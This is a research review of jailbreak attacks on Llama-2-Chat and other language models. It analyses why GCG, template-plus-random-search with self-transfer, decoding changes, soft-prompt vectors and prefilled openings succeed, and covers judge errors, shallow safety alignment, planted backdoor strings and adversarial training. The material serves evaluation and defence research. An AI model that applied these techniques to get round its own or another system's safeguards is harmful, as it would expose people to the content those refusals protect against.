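Wang and colleagues scored the same answers in both ways. They checked for their listed phrases only in the first few words of an answer, so that method misses this kind of late refusal. The table includes the full random search attack for comparison, although that study used a different phrase list and different instructions for GPT-4.

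| Attack on the 7B model | GPT-4 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate suffixes | 48% | 51% |
| GCG, one shared suffix, 100 new requests | 87% | 99% |
| AutoDAN | 35% | 56% |
| AutoDAN followed by GCG | 86% | 87% |
| Template, random search and self-transfer | 100% | 90% |

When GCG uses separate suffixes, as in the JailbreakBench test, GPT-4 accepts three fewer answers in 100 than the list of phrases does, or 94% as many. To lower GCG's success rate to 3%, a stricter judge would have to reject about 94% of the answers that the list accepts. There could be more late refusals than the small difference suggests if GPT-4 also accepted many answers that begin with a stock refusal, but that seems unlikely.

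Late refusals do matter for other models and other attacks. On Gemma-7B, GCG's success rate was 90% when judged by the list of phrases and 63% when judged by GPT-4. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis noticed that Gemma often begins to comply and then refuses, sometimes mid-answer. On Llama-2-Chat, the two judges' success rates differ by 21 points for AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. The gap evidently depends on the attack, and it is small for GCG on Llama-2-Chat.

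Vicuna offers another check. In Wang and colleagues' test, GCG broke Vicuna-13B on 97% of AdvBench requests with GPT-4 as judge. In the JailbreakBench test it broke 80%, so the new requests and the new judge together cost it 17 points. If they removed the same proportion of GCG's successes on Llama-2-Chat, its 48% would fall to

48% × 80/97 ≈ 40%

The requests don't explain the rest either, since Jia and colleagues reported 44% for GCG on 50 JailbreakBench requests.

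The revised PAIR paper gives a similar figure of 2%, which seems to support the 3%. But the same researchers worked on PAIR and JailbreakBench, so the two tests may share code and settings. A detail of how those tests ran GCG could explain the low figures.

The small number of late refusals also raises doubts about the I-GCG ablation. Jia and colleagues lengthened the target phrase to stop the model from agreeing and then refusing, and the success rate rose by 28 points. If only about three in 100 GCG answers fail this way, preventing those failures can't explain most of the gain. The longer phrase may have helped for some other reason, such as a longer search.

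Beyer and colleagues measured how much judges disagree by having the HarmBench judge and the judge from StrongREJECT, another benchmark, score about 5.3 million answers. The success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and up to 24 for some models. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from at least two judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. The random search study comes close to this, with four judges and a manual inspection, while GCG's 3% comes from a single judge.

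### A system prompt that disappears

Newer versions of FastChat leave out Meta's safety system prompt. A test program uses the model's name to look up a template in the library, which supplies the text that goes around the user's message. Both older and newer versions produce a valid prompt and a normal answer without any error message, so only someone who prints the full prompt would notice the change.

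Researchers also disagree about whether Llama-2-Chat has a system prompt by default. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that they use default system prompts, which for Llama-2-Chat means the safety text. Beyer and colleagues test Llama-2-Chat without a system prompt, which they describe as Meta's recommendation. "Default settings" in a paper could therefore mean with or without the safety text.

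Wang and colleagues left the system prompt out of their main GCG tests because Llama 3 was released without one and they wanted to treat the whole Llama family alike. They then repeated the tests with Meta's safety system prompt. They also note that the original AutoDAN paper, the source of the 43% in the list of GCG results, used no system prompt.

| Model and judge | No system prompt, 500 steps | Safety system prompt, 1,000 steps |
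|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPT-4 | 48% | 46% |
| 7B, refusal phrases | 51% | 51% |
| 13B, GPT-4 | 47% | 56% |
| 13B, refusal phrases | 47% | 65% |

The safety prompt seems to make hardly any difference on the 7B model, and GCG did better with it on the 13B model. But GCG also ran for twice as many steps with the prompt, which may have made up for the harder target. Wang and colleagues report that with the prompt, the models are harder to break and the search takes longer to converge. The effect of the prompt at an equal number of steps is unknown.

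The comparison does show that GCG can overcome the safety prompt. With the prompt in place, a search of twice the usual length still succeeded on nearly half of the requests to the 7B model. Boreiko and colleagues also kept the prompt, and GCG succeeded on 36% of their requests. The prompt may have contributed to the 3% success rate on JailbreakBench, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

With the safety prompt in place, the two judges also disagree more often. On the 13B model the gap between them grew from zero to nine points, though on the 7B model it was still only five. The prompt may lead the model to reconsider after it has agreed, or the longer search may have found more suffixes that make the model say it will comply without actually complying.

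### One blank token

A much smaller error can distort results more than a missing system prompt. Llama 2 begins every answer with a token for a blank space. Converting the answer into readable text removes this token, so a researcher who reads the answers never sees it.

GCG scores a suffix by how probable it makes the target opening. If the program places "Sure" at the start of the answer, it measures the probability of "Sure" at a position where the model nearly always writes the blank. The search must then first make the blank less likely, which Beyer and colleagues say is much harder than displacing an ordinary word. The correct program inserts the blank itself and scores "Sure" at the next position. The usual software doesn't insert the blank automatically, even with the right template.

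In a test on the 7B Llama-2-Chat with 100 HarmBench requests and no system prompt, GCG broke 63% of the requests after 250 steps when the target was misplaced and 91% when it was placed correctly. This 28-point difference equals the largest gain from any single change in the I-GCG ablation. An attack with a correctly placed target would look far better than a GCG baseline with a misplaced one, even if its method were no better.

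Both figures count a request as broken if the suffix from any step worked, so the program had up to 250 chances per request. Liao and Sun found that GCG often discards working suffixes, so testing only the last one would probably have produced lower figures. Even so, 91% is high for plain GCG with half the standard number of steps. It is unclear which of the earlier tests placed the target correctly. A misplaced target, the safety prompt and a single final attempt might together explain a result as low as 3%, but nobody has published a test that combines them.

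Beyer and colleagues then varied other details of GCG tests on Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time. They think a careful researcher might have used any of these versions.

| Change to the reference set-up | GCG success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Different chat template, from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Looser filter for suffixes that no user could type | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the suffix | 73% |
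| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

These tests used 100 requests each, so most of the differences could be chance. The drop in success rate without the system message is too large to be chance, and it is the opposite of what one would expect from removing a safety prompt. But Llama 3.1 has a different template from Llama 2, and its standard system message isn't the Llama 2 safety text. The result therefore shows that a system message can change the success rate a great deal, but not whether it raises or lowers the rate on Llama-2-Chat.

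The filter in the third row removes suffixes that can't be reproduced from text. GCG manipulates tokens, but a user can only send text. When the tokeniser splits that text into tokens again, it may merge the end of the request with the beginning of the suffix, so the model receives different tokens from those the search tested. Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used GCG programs, including the one in HarmBench, often fail to remove these suffixes. Leaving them in makes an attack look stronger than it is, which is the opposite of the misplaced target's effect.

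### Greedy and sampled answers

Most tests of Llama-2-Chat use greedy decoding, but ordinary chatbots usually choose at random among the likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice favours the most probable ones. At temperature *T*, a token with probability pᵢ gets the new probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose the model gives the agreeing word a probability of 5% and the refusing word 95%. Greedy decoding always produces the refusal, so the success rate is zero. At a temperature of 1, the model begins by agreeing in one of every 20 answers, and at a temperature of 2 in almost one of every five. Someone who asked 50 times at a temperature of 1 would have a 92% chance of getting at least one answer that begins by agreeing.

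In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that an attacker could weaken the refusals of open models, including Llama-2-Chat, by changing the decoding settings, without any adversarial suffix. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer controls these settings.

The decoding method probably explains little of the difference between GCG's and random search's results, because tests of both generally used greedy decoding. It matters more for the near-zero results that gave the model its reputation for resisting jailbreaks. A prompt that scores 0% under greedy decoding might still succeed occasionally when the model samples its answers. Conversely, Beyer and colleagues note that a suffix that works under greedy decoding may work less reliably with sampling.

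### What 50 requests can show

Even with a perfect judge and identical settings, a success rate measured on 50 requests is only an estimate of the rate on similar requests. Beyer and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval for expressing this uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on *k* of *n* requests, the 95% interval for the true rate *p* is

B(0.025; k, n − k + 1) < p < B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

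where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* has a share *q* of its probability. If every request succeeds, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is the rate at which a perfect score would happen 2.5% of the time. For 50 out of 50,

p⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.93

An attack that fails on one request in 14 on average could therefore still get a perfect score on 50 requests. The table gives the intervals for the main results on the 7B model.

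| Attack | Requests | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, random search and self-transfer | AdvBench | 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Template and random search | AdvBench | 25 of 50 | 36% to 64% |
| GCG, Chao and colleagues | AdvBench | 27 of 50 | 39% to 68% |
| PAIR, Chao and colleagues | AdvBench | 5 of 50 | 3% to 22% |
| PAIR, Mehrotra and colleagues | AdvBench | 0 of 50 | 0% to 7% |
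| Template, random search and self-transfer | JailbreakBench | 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| GCG | JailbreakBench | 3 of 100 | 1% to 9% |

Chance can't explain the difference between 3% and 90%, or between 50% and 100%. The evidence for self-transfer is even stronger than the intervals suggest, because both versions of the attack used the same 50 requests. On 25 of them, the attack succeeded only with self-transfer, and there were none where it succeeded only without it. If self-transfer made no difference, each of those 25 results would be equally likely to go the other way, and the chance of all 25 favoring self-transfer would be about one in 33 million.

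Smaller differences are much less certain. The results don't show whether GCG or random search with a template is better, since 27 and 25 successes are practically the same. In the I-GCG ablation, the new target phrase succeeded on 41 requests and the borrowed starting point on 34, with intervals of 69% to 91% and 53% to 80%. These intervals overlap enough that the ranking could be due to chance.

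Wang and colleagues' own method, AttnGCG, has a similar problem. It adds a term to GCG's loss that rewards suffixes that get more of the model's attention, and it raised the success rate on the 7B model from 48% to 58%. With 100 requests, that gain is only about 1.4 standard errors. AttnGCG also did better than GCG on all seven models in the main test, which is more convincing, although the gain on one of them was a single point.

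The intervals also leave out several kinds of uncertainty. They are calculated as if the requests were a random sample, but Chao and colleagues chose the 50 AdvBench requests to be distinct from one another. Results on this set are weak evidence about requests in other languages or longer conversations. Andriushchenko and colleagues also developed their attack on these requests. The 90% on JailbreakBench may be a better guide to new requests, though that benchmark includes some AdvBench requests too.

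Larger test sets would take a lot of computation, since GCG evaluates so many candidates for each request. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that a small set is enough when the effect is large. They give the random search study as an example, saying it demonstrated "convincingly" with 50 requests that adaptive attacks can reach very high success rates.

### The reversal after these corrections

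The finding that Llama-2-Chat complies with nearly all of these requests under the new attack holds up well. Under the strictest of the four judges, the attack on the 7B model still succeeded on 44 of 50 requests (88%, with an interval of 76% to 95%). Even the bottom of that range is far above the highest rate compatible with PAIR's results. The safety system prompt was in place throughout, so the high success rate wasn't due to leaving it out.

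The gain from self-transfer also holds, because both versions of the attack used the same judge, requests, template and system prompt. The 100% for I-GCG is more vulnerable to judge errors, but it is far too high to be a chance result if the true rate were 54%.

The comparison with GCG needs the largest correction. The 87-point gap on JailbreakBench is too large to be noise, but it is a poor measure of how much the newer attack improved on GCG. Most other tests of GCG with separate suffixes on the same weights found success rates between 20% and 70%, and neither the judge nor the requests explain the 3% here. GCG reached 91% in a test that placed its target correctly and tried the suffix from every step. That test had no safety prompt and used other requests, so it doesn't prove that GCG would have matched random search under equal conditions. But it suggests that some of the resistance researchers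 saw in 2023 came from faults in their own test programs.

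## Experiments that separate a weak search from a robust model

Success rates alone can't show whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the search is weak. A few experiments address this more directly, either by giving the search a problem known to have a solution or by examining what safety training changed in the model.

### Problems with a known solution

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues set out these two explanations in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023), before Llama-2-Chat and GCG appeared. They tried two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three models. The attacker could insert 30 tokens into a harmless conversation, before or after the user's question, and had to make the model write a particular toxic word or short phrase.

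| Model | ARCA, tokens before | ARCA, tokens after | GBDA, tokens before | GBDA, tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA, tuned for chat without safety training | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

When the tokens came before the question, ARCA did as badly on the LLaMA chat model as on Vicuna, so safety training can't explain why the attack failed in that setting. Vicuna looks robust in this table, but a month later GCG broke it on 99% of requests in a different task.

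To check the attacks themselves, Carlini and colleagues built test cases known to have a solution. They used GPT-2, which is small enough for a brute-force search, and made each case as follows.

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia and put a short string of tokens in front of it. Try every possible string, or a million random ones if there are too many.
2. Record which token GPT-2 writes next each time. After "Barack" it is almost always "Obama", but if the string opened a bracket just before the name, the model may close the bracket instead.
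3. Make one of the rare outcomes the target, and see whether the attack finds any string that produces it.

About one string in a million produced the target. Given as many tokens as the known solution had, ARCA found a solution in 11.1% of cases and GBDA in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still found one in only 30.6% and 9.5%. Blind guessing with 256,000 tries, the budget of one standard GCG run, would solve

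1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^256,000 ≈ 23%

of the cases. That is twice ARCA's rate at the original length, though ARCA may have tried fewer strings.

These pass rates show that a failed attack is weak evidence that no solution exists. ARCA always fails when there is no solution, but it also fails 89% of the time when there is one. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that a solution exists by 0.89, which lowers a prior probability of 50% only to 47%.

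The test is a limited guide to Llama-2-Chat. GPT-2 has no refusals to overcome, the targets were harmless tokens, and it is unclear whether more or fewer than one in a million suffixes work on Llama-2-Chat. The test also didn't cover GCG.

The successful attacks of 2024 turned Llama-2-Chat's test sets into known-solution tests, where each request is known to have a working attack. Jia and colleagues found a suffix for all 50 of their requests, so plain GCG's 54% on that set measures how often it finds a suffix when one exists, and in all 23 failures the search missed one. At that rate, a failed GCG search multiplies the odds that a suffix exists by 0.46. That is evidence of robustness, but it would only lower an even chance to 32%. The random search result is less suitable for this purpose because its solutions include a long template, and GCG never searched among prompts of that kind.

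Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a known-solution test on models closely related to Llama-2-Chat. They trained five copies of the base Llama 2 7B model to refuse harmful requests, and planted a secret string in each copy that switches the refusals off. Contestants then looked for strings of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible, according to a reward model.

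Across the five models, scores were −37.7 with the planted strings and 12.0 without any string, where lower scores mean more harmful answers. The best of the twelve teams closed 91% of that gap and the third-placed team 65%, while five teams closed less than a quarter. Those five teams would have had some reason to call the models safe, even though each model had a planted string that removed its refusals.

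Andriushchenko and colleagues won the competition with a modified random search. The plain version was very inefficient on this problem, so they compared the five models' embeddings to find tokens that the poisoned training had altered. This cut the list of candidates from 32,000 to a few dozen for most of the models. An attacker with only one model couldn't make this comparison. They also used gradients to shorten the list, which on the fourth model led them to a string that worked better than the planted one and shared no tokens with it.

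### Attacks on the input vectors

A token search can use only the embeddings, or vectors, that belong to real tokens. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) removed that restriction on the 7B Llama-2-Chat. They appended 1, 5 or 20 vectors to the request and changed the numbers in them directly, without limiting how far the vectors could move from any real token. Each step adjusts all the vectors at once:

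e ← e − α · sign(∇L)

Here e is the vectors, L is the loss on an opening that agrees to the request, and α is the step size. Each step changes every number in e by 0.001 in whichever direction lowers the loss. The search ran for 200 steps, and the program tested an answer every ten steps.

| Answers that count | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first one after the attack triggers agreement | 53.8% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
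| Any answer during the search | 89.4% | 96.7% | 100% |

The search was also fast, taking nine steps on average to get an affirmative response from the model. This suggests that much of GCG's difficulty with Llama-2-Chat came from having to search over tokens. Meta's safety training had left the model able to write these answers and hadn't covered all the inputs that bring them out.

However, the 100% needs some discounting. Answers were judged using a list of refusal phrases, and the second row allows about 20 attempts at each request. More importantly, Schwinn and colleagues placed an agreeing opening after the instruction and the vectors, then generated each answer from there. Adding such an opening is itself a jailbreak, so the vectors may not account for the whole result.

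Even if attacks that optimise input vectors directly always succeeded, that wouldn't prove that a token string with the same effect exists, because optimised vectors rarely match real tokens, and replacing each one with the nearest token can destroy the attack's effect. If a thorough search over all vectors had failed, that would have been more informative, because every token string is also a list of vectors, so a search over tokens would have failed too.

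The attack also fails to distinguish between models if any answer during the search counts. With 20 vectors, its success rate was then at least 97.9% on all four models in the comparison. If only the first agreeing answer counts, the rate was 68.5% on Llama-2-Chat and between 93% and 98% on the other three, so Meta's training evidently made some difference even against this attack.

Carlini and colleagues had seen much the same with images, which an attacker can also alter continuously. Their attacks succeeded every time on the models they tested that accept images. They conjectured that a better text attack would also work on safety-trained models, but couldn't prove it. The searches of 2024 were the first to confirm this for Llama-2-Chat.

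### Where in the answer the refusal sits

The ease of these attacks raises the question of what Meta's training had changed. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the 7B Llama-2-Chat with the base model from which Meta made it. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written, and fed the answers to both models token by token. At each position *k* they measured how far apart the two models' predictions were, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

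Dₖ = Σ p_chat(v) · log [ p_chat(v) / p_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer. The divergence is zero where the models assign the same probabilities. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Safety training had mostly changed how the model begins an answer and had much less effect on how it continues a harmful answer already under way.

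This explains how raising the probability of a single word can be enough. The log-probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* splits into two parts:

log p(h | x) = log p(h₁ | x) + log p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can make a whole answer very unlikely by lowering the probability of only its first part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model assigns the agreeing first word a log-probability of −1 and the chat model assigns it −12, while both assign the same probabilities to the rest of the answer. A suffix that raises the first word's log-probability by 11 then undoes the training's entire effect on that answer without changing the probabilities of the later words.

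Qi and colleagues think ordinary safety training makes this outcome likely. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. During reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once it always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful beginnings it could learn to recover from.

Three further experiments support the idea that the opening of an answer matters this much. In the first, the base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with a stock refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal's wording. Llama-2-Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

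In the reverse experiment, they started Llama-2-Chat's answers with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The share of harmful answers rose from almost zero to 42.1% with five tokens and 57.0% with 40, so most of the effect came from the first five. The model still avoided a harmful answer in 43% of cases after 40 tokens, which means its refusals don't depend only on how the answer begins.

The remaining experiment changed the weights by fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, strong over the first five tokens and weak after that, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

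These results don't show that one word is enough by itself, since the shortest harmful opening with a reported figure has five tokens. In the random search attack, the template prescribed the rest of the first sentence. The opening also matters more on some models than others. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tried three versions of an inserted opening on newer models and counted the attack on a request as successful if any version worked. It succeeded on 99% of requests for Qwen3-8B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 22% for Gemma-7B.

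### Training refusals that begin late

If refusals fail because they sit at the start of the answer, then teaching the model to refuse later should make it harder to jailbreak. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat on 256 examples, each made up of a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. The training minimised

−log p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

so the model learned to write the refusal after it had apparently written *k* tokens of the harmful answer. They set *k* to zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise drew it at random between 1 and 100. They mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original answers so that it would stay useful. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

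| Attack | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Inserted opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, the 330 requests from the comparison above | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed decoding settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The inserted openings nearly stopped working, as the explanation predicts. The drop for GCG matters more here because it means many of GCG's successes on the original model depended on the lack of later refusals. But GCG kept about half its success rate on one set of requests and more than a quarter on the other. Also, half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals, so extra training of the usual kind may explain part of the improvement.

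The 19% can also be doubted for the same reason as the earlier results on Llama-2-Chat, because it measures only one search method against the retrained model. An attacker who knew about the training could add a template, reuse an existing suffix or score tokens further into the answer. The experiment is good evidence about why GCG worked on the original model, but much weaker evidence that the new model is robust.

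*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged safety training with a standard method on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, the staged training suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did. Models trained in stages also resisted inserted openings better.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model can have a clear internal signal of harmfulness while writing a harmful answer. The signal is strongest at the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. If a program inserts those tokens partway through the answer, the signal also appears there and grows clearer as the harmful text gets longer. This suggests that models rarely refuse partway through an answer because they were never trained to, not because they can't tell that the text is harmful.

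### Why one suffix works on many requests

Those same special tokens may explain why self-transfer works. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* found that GCG suffixes act mainly on the few tokens between the user's message and the answer. In a sample of 1,000 successful jailbreaks, blocking attention from those tokens to the suffix made nearly all of them fail, while blocking attention from the answer to the suffix only occasionally made one fail.

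The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one success and one failure on the same request. Copying the attention output at those few tokens from the successful attack into the failed one turned most of the failures into jailbreaks. The suffix therefore has most of its effect before the model writes its first word.

But the suffix does more than produce an agreeing opening. When the program supplied that opening itself, blocking the same attention still defeated most of the attacks for most suffixes.

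To measure a suffix's influence, the study calculates what share of the attention output at the last token before the answer comes from the suffix:

D = ⟨Y_suffix, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²

Y is the total attention output at that token in one layer, and Y_suffix is the part contributed by the suffix. The shares of all the tokens in the prompt add up to 1. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the influence of the other kinds of added text compared, including hand-written jailbreaks, and the request's own share shrank accordingly.

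If the suffix largely drowns out the request at the point where the model settles on refusing or complying, it should matter less what the request is. The measurements fit this. Across 350 suffixes, those with more influence also worked on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55. This is only a moderate correlation, but two interventions support it:

- **Strengthening the effect.** Adding a term to GCG's loss that rewards this attention raised the share of requests on which an average suffix worked from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1.
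- **Weakening the effect.** Scaling down the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's message to those tokens cut GCG's success rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2 and to 24% on Llama 3.1, on a set of prompts chosen for the test.

An attacker who starts from a suffix that already has this influence doesn't have to build it up again for each request. The study makes the same point and cites the reused suffixes in both 2024 attacks, although its own experiment started from hand-written jailbreaks.

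It did not test Llama-2. Most of the analysis used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with checks on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. On Llama 3.1, the closest relative of Llama-2-Chat, the average GCG suffix worked on only 2% of requests. But the suffix that Andriushchenko and colleagues borrowed seems to have worked on most requests with little or no change. They may have found an unusually strong suffix, and their template probably helped too, because it makes the prompts much more alike.

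*JailbreakLens* (2024) provides some evidence from Llama-2 itself. It measured the activity of two attention heads in the 7B model, one associated with agreeing and one with refusing. GCG prompts raised the agreement signal from −0.02 to 0.98 but didn't lower the refusal signal. This fits the idea that a suffix pushes the model into agreeing without removing its tendency to refuse, and could explain why some answers agree first and refuse later. But the refusal figures are hard to interpret, because the paper describes a fall from 1.0 to 0.9997 under another attack as complete suppression.

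Schwinn and colleagues' vectors give more direct evidence that Llama-2-Chat has a weakness that can be exploited across different requests. They optimised one shared set of vectors on a quarter of their requests and tested it on the rest. At some point in the search it worked on at least 98.5% of these unseen requests, and the final version worked on 67% to 90%, depending on the number of vectors. This shows that an input can switch off Llama-2-Chat's refusals for requests that weren't used to optimise it. It doesn't show how easily a token search could find a shared suffix, because the attack used vectors instead of tokens.

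## Whether other models and defences followed the same course

Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, specifically to withstand GCG, and released it with HarmBench. They used adversarial training, in which a program attacks the model during training and the model learns to refuse the prompts it finds. GCG succeeded on only 6% of HarmBench's requests against R2D2, a far lower rate than against Llama-2-Chat.

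The attack that had worked on Llama-2-Chat almost completely failed on R2D2, but Andriushchenko and colleagues still jailbroke R2D2 on all 50 of their AdvBench requests. The table compares the results for the two models, as judged by GPT-4.

| Attack | R2D2 | Llama-2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Main template alone | 8% | 0% |
| Main template, random search and self-transfer | 12% | 100% |
| Second template alone | 90% | 0% |
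| Second template and random search | 100% | not reported |
| Second template, random search and self-transfer | not reported | 76% |

Self-transfer, which starts random search from a borrowed suffix, had been decisive on Llama-2-Chat. On R2D2, adding random search and self-transfer to the template with a list of rules produced two more successes out of 50 requests. The second template, which shows the model an example answer instead of the rules, succeeded on 45 requests without any search.

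Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to R2D2's training, which had taught it to refuse one kind of prompt, a request followed by an adversarial suffix. A prompt with a different structure could therefore get past it. This is probably only part of the explanation, because R2D2 also refused 92% of the requests when the main template was used without an optimised suffix.

Other models needed other changes.

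| Model | What fell short | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | nothing | Main template alone, 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Main template alone, 28% | The same template with random search and self-transfer, 96% |
| GPT-4o | Main template alone, 0%, and not much more with random search | A custom template, 72%, or 100% with random search and self-transfer |
| Claude 3 Opus | A prompt and suffix transferred from GPT-4, 0% | Writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, 100% |

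The most important change to the attack therefore depends on the model. A tester who had concluded from Llama-2-Chat that a strong attack needs a borrowed suffix would have measured a 12% attack success rate on R2D2 and might have called that model robust.

### The precedent in image classifiers

Defences for image classifiers had followed the same course several years earlier. They were meant to stop adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none had been mathematically proven to do so.

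Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a step with no derivative. Attacks that followed the gradient failed, even though images that would fool the classifier still existed close to the original. Athalye and colleagues approximated a useful gradient and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

One of the six defences resized and padded each image at random. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They dismissed a broader attack that would cover many more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack that averaged over the random choices and reduced accuracy to zero.

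The two defences whose claims survived both used adversarial training. Under attack, the classifiers labelled 47% and 15% of images correctly, and their developers had not claimed more than that. The training protected them only against the kind of change they had trained on, in which each pixel could change only slightly. An attacker who writes prompts has no comparable limit, and R2D2's training covered only a small part of what such an attacker could write.

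Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is failing because of its own flaws rather than the strength of the defence. One sign is that attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them, since an attacker who has the gradients can always ignore them. On JailbreakBench, GCG, which uses gradients, had a 3% success rate against Llama-2-Chat, while a random search attack without gradients did much better. That gap should have raised suspicion about GCG's result, although the random search attack also had the help of a template and a borrowed suffix.

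Another sign of a faulty attack on an image classifier is that it fails even when the attacker may change the image without limit, since the attacker could simply replace the image with a picture of something else. This sign doesn't carry over to language models. A model could in principle refuse every harmful request, however the attacker words it, so an attack might fail because no jailbreak exists.

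According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of researchers who tested their defences with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. They got past all thirteen and found that most gave no protection at all.

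These results are a reason for caution about evaluations described as "adaptive" as well as about the defences themselves. Developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering what it would take to break their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. They also found that many tests used a loss that was a poor guide to whether an attack would succeed, so even a perfect search could have failed. GCG's loss has the same problem.

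Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all of them doesn't show that every defence fails. Even in a random sample, thirteen failures out of thirteen would be compatible with up to a quarter of published defences being sound. Adversarial training remains the main exception. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as robust in practice, but notes that it works poorly for large models, doesn't protect against other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

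### Forbidding a single word

A jailbreak test depends on a judge's idea of harm, so a defence can fail either because its developers defined harm badly or because the model doesn't follow that definition. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, removed the first possibility by defining an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "purple". They then tried to stop three 7B models, including Llama-2-Chat, from writing the word.

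Kim and colleagues fine-tuned each model on questions that invite the forbidden word, and the models then avoided it in their answers to all 285 test questions. With GCG suffixes added, the models used the word in at least 96% of answers. Kim and colleagues next trained the models on questions with such suffixes attached. They tested the retrained models first on other suffixes made for the earlier versions, then on suffixes made for the retrained versions. The table shows the share of answers without the forbidden word.

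| Model after adversarial training | Ordinary questions | Suffixes made for the earlier version | Suffixes made for this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT, tuned to follow instructions | 100% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |

The results in the middle column would be impressive on their own. The suffixes were new to the models, but the search that produced them targeted an earlier version.

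The models also did worse after adversarial training when Kim and colleagues asked the questions in French and checked the answers for the French word for purple. Vicuna's share of safe answers fell from 99.6% to 24.6%, and Llama-2-Chat's fell from 98.6% to 73.3%. Like R2D2, the models had become better at resisting one kind of attack without becoming safer in general.

Llama-2-Chat was again the hardest of the three to attack. Neither GCG nor people writing prompts by hand got the retrained model to write the word while its usual chat format was in place, with markers showing where the user's message begins and ends. The closest they came was odd mixtures of capital and small letters. The 7.7% comes from an attack that removed those markers, which anyone with the weights can do but a user of a hosted chatbot generally can't.

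Kim and colleagues also tested defences that work on the prompt without changing the fine-tuned model. On Llama-2-Chat, paraphrasing the prompt kept 99.6% of answers safe against ordinary GCG suffixes, and a filter for improbable text kept all of them safe. Attacks adapted to each defence lowered these figures to 17.9% and 24.2%. With a system prompt that forbade the word, 86.3% of answers stayed safe against suffixes found without that prompt, but only 0.7% stayed safe against suffixes found with it in place.

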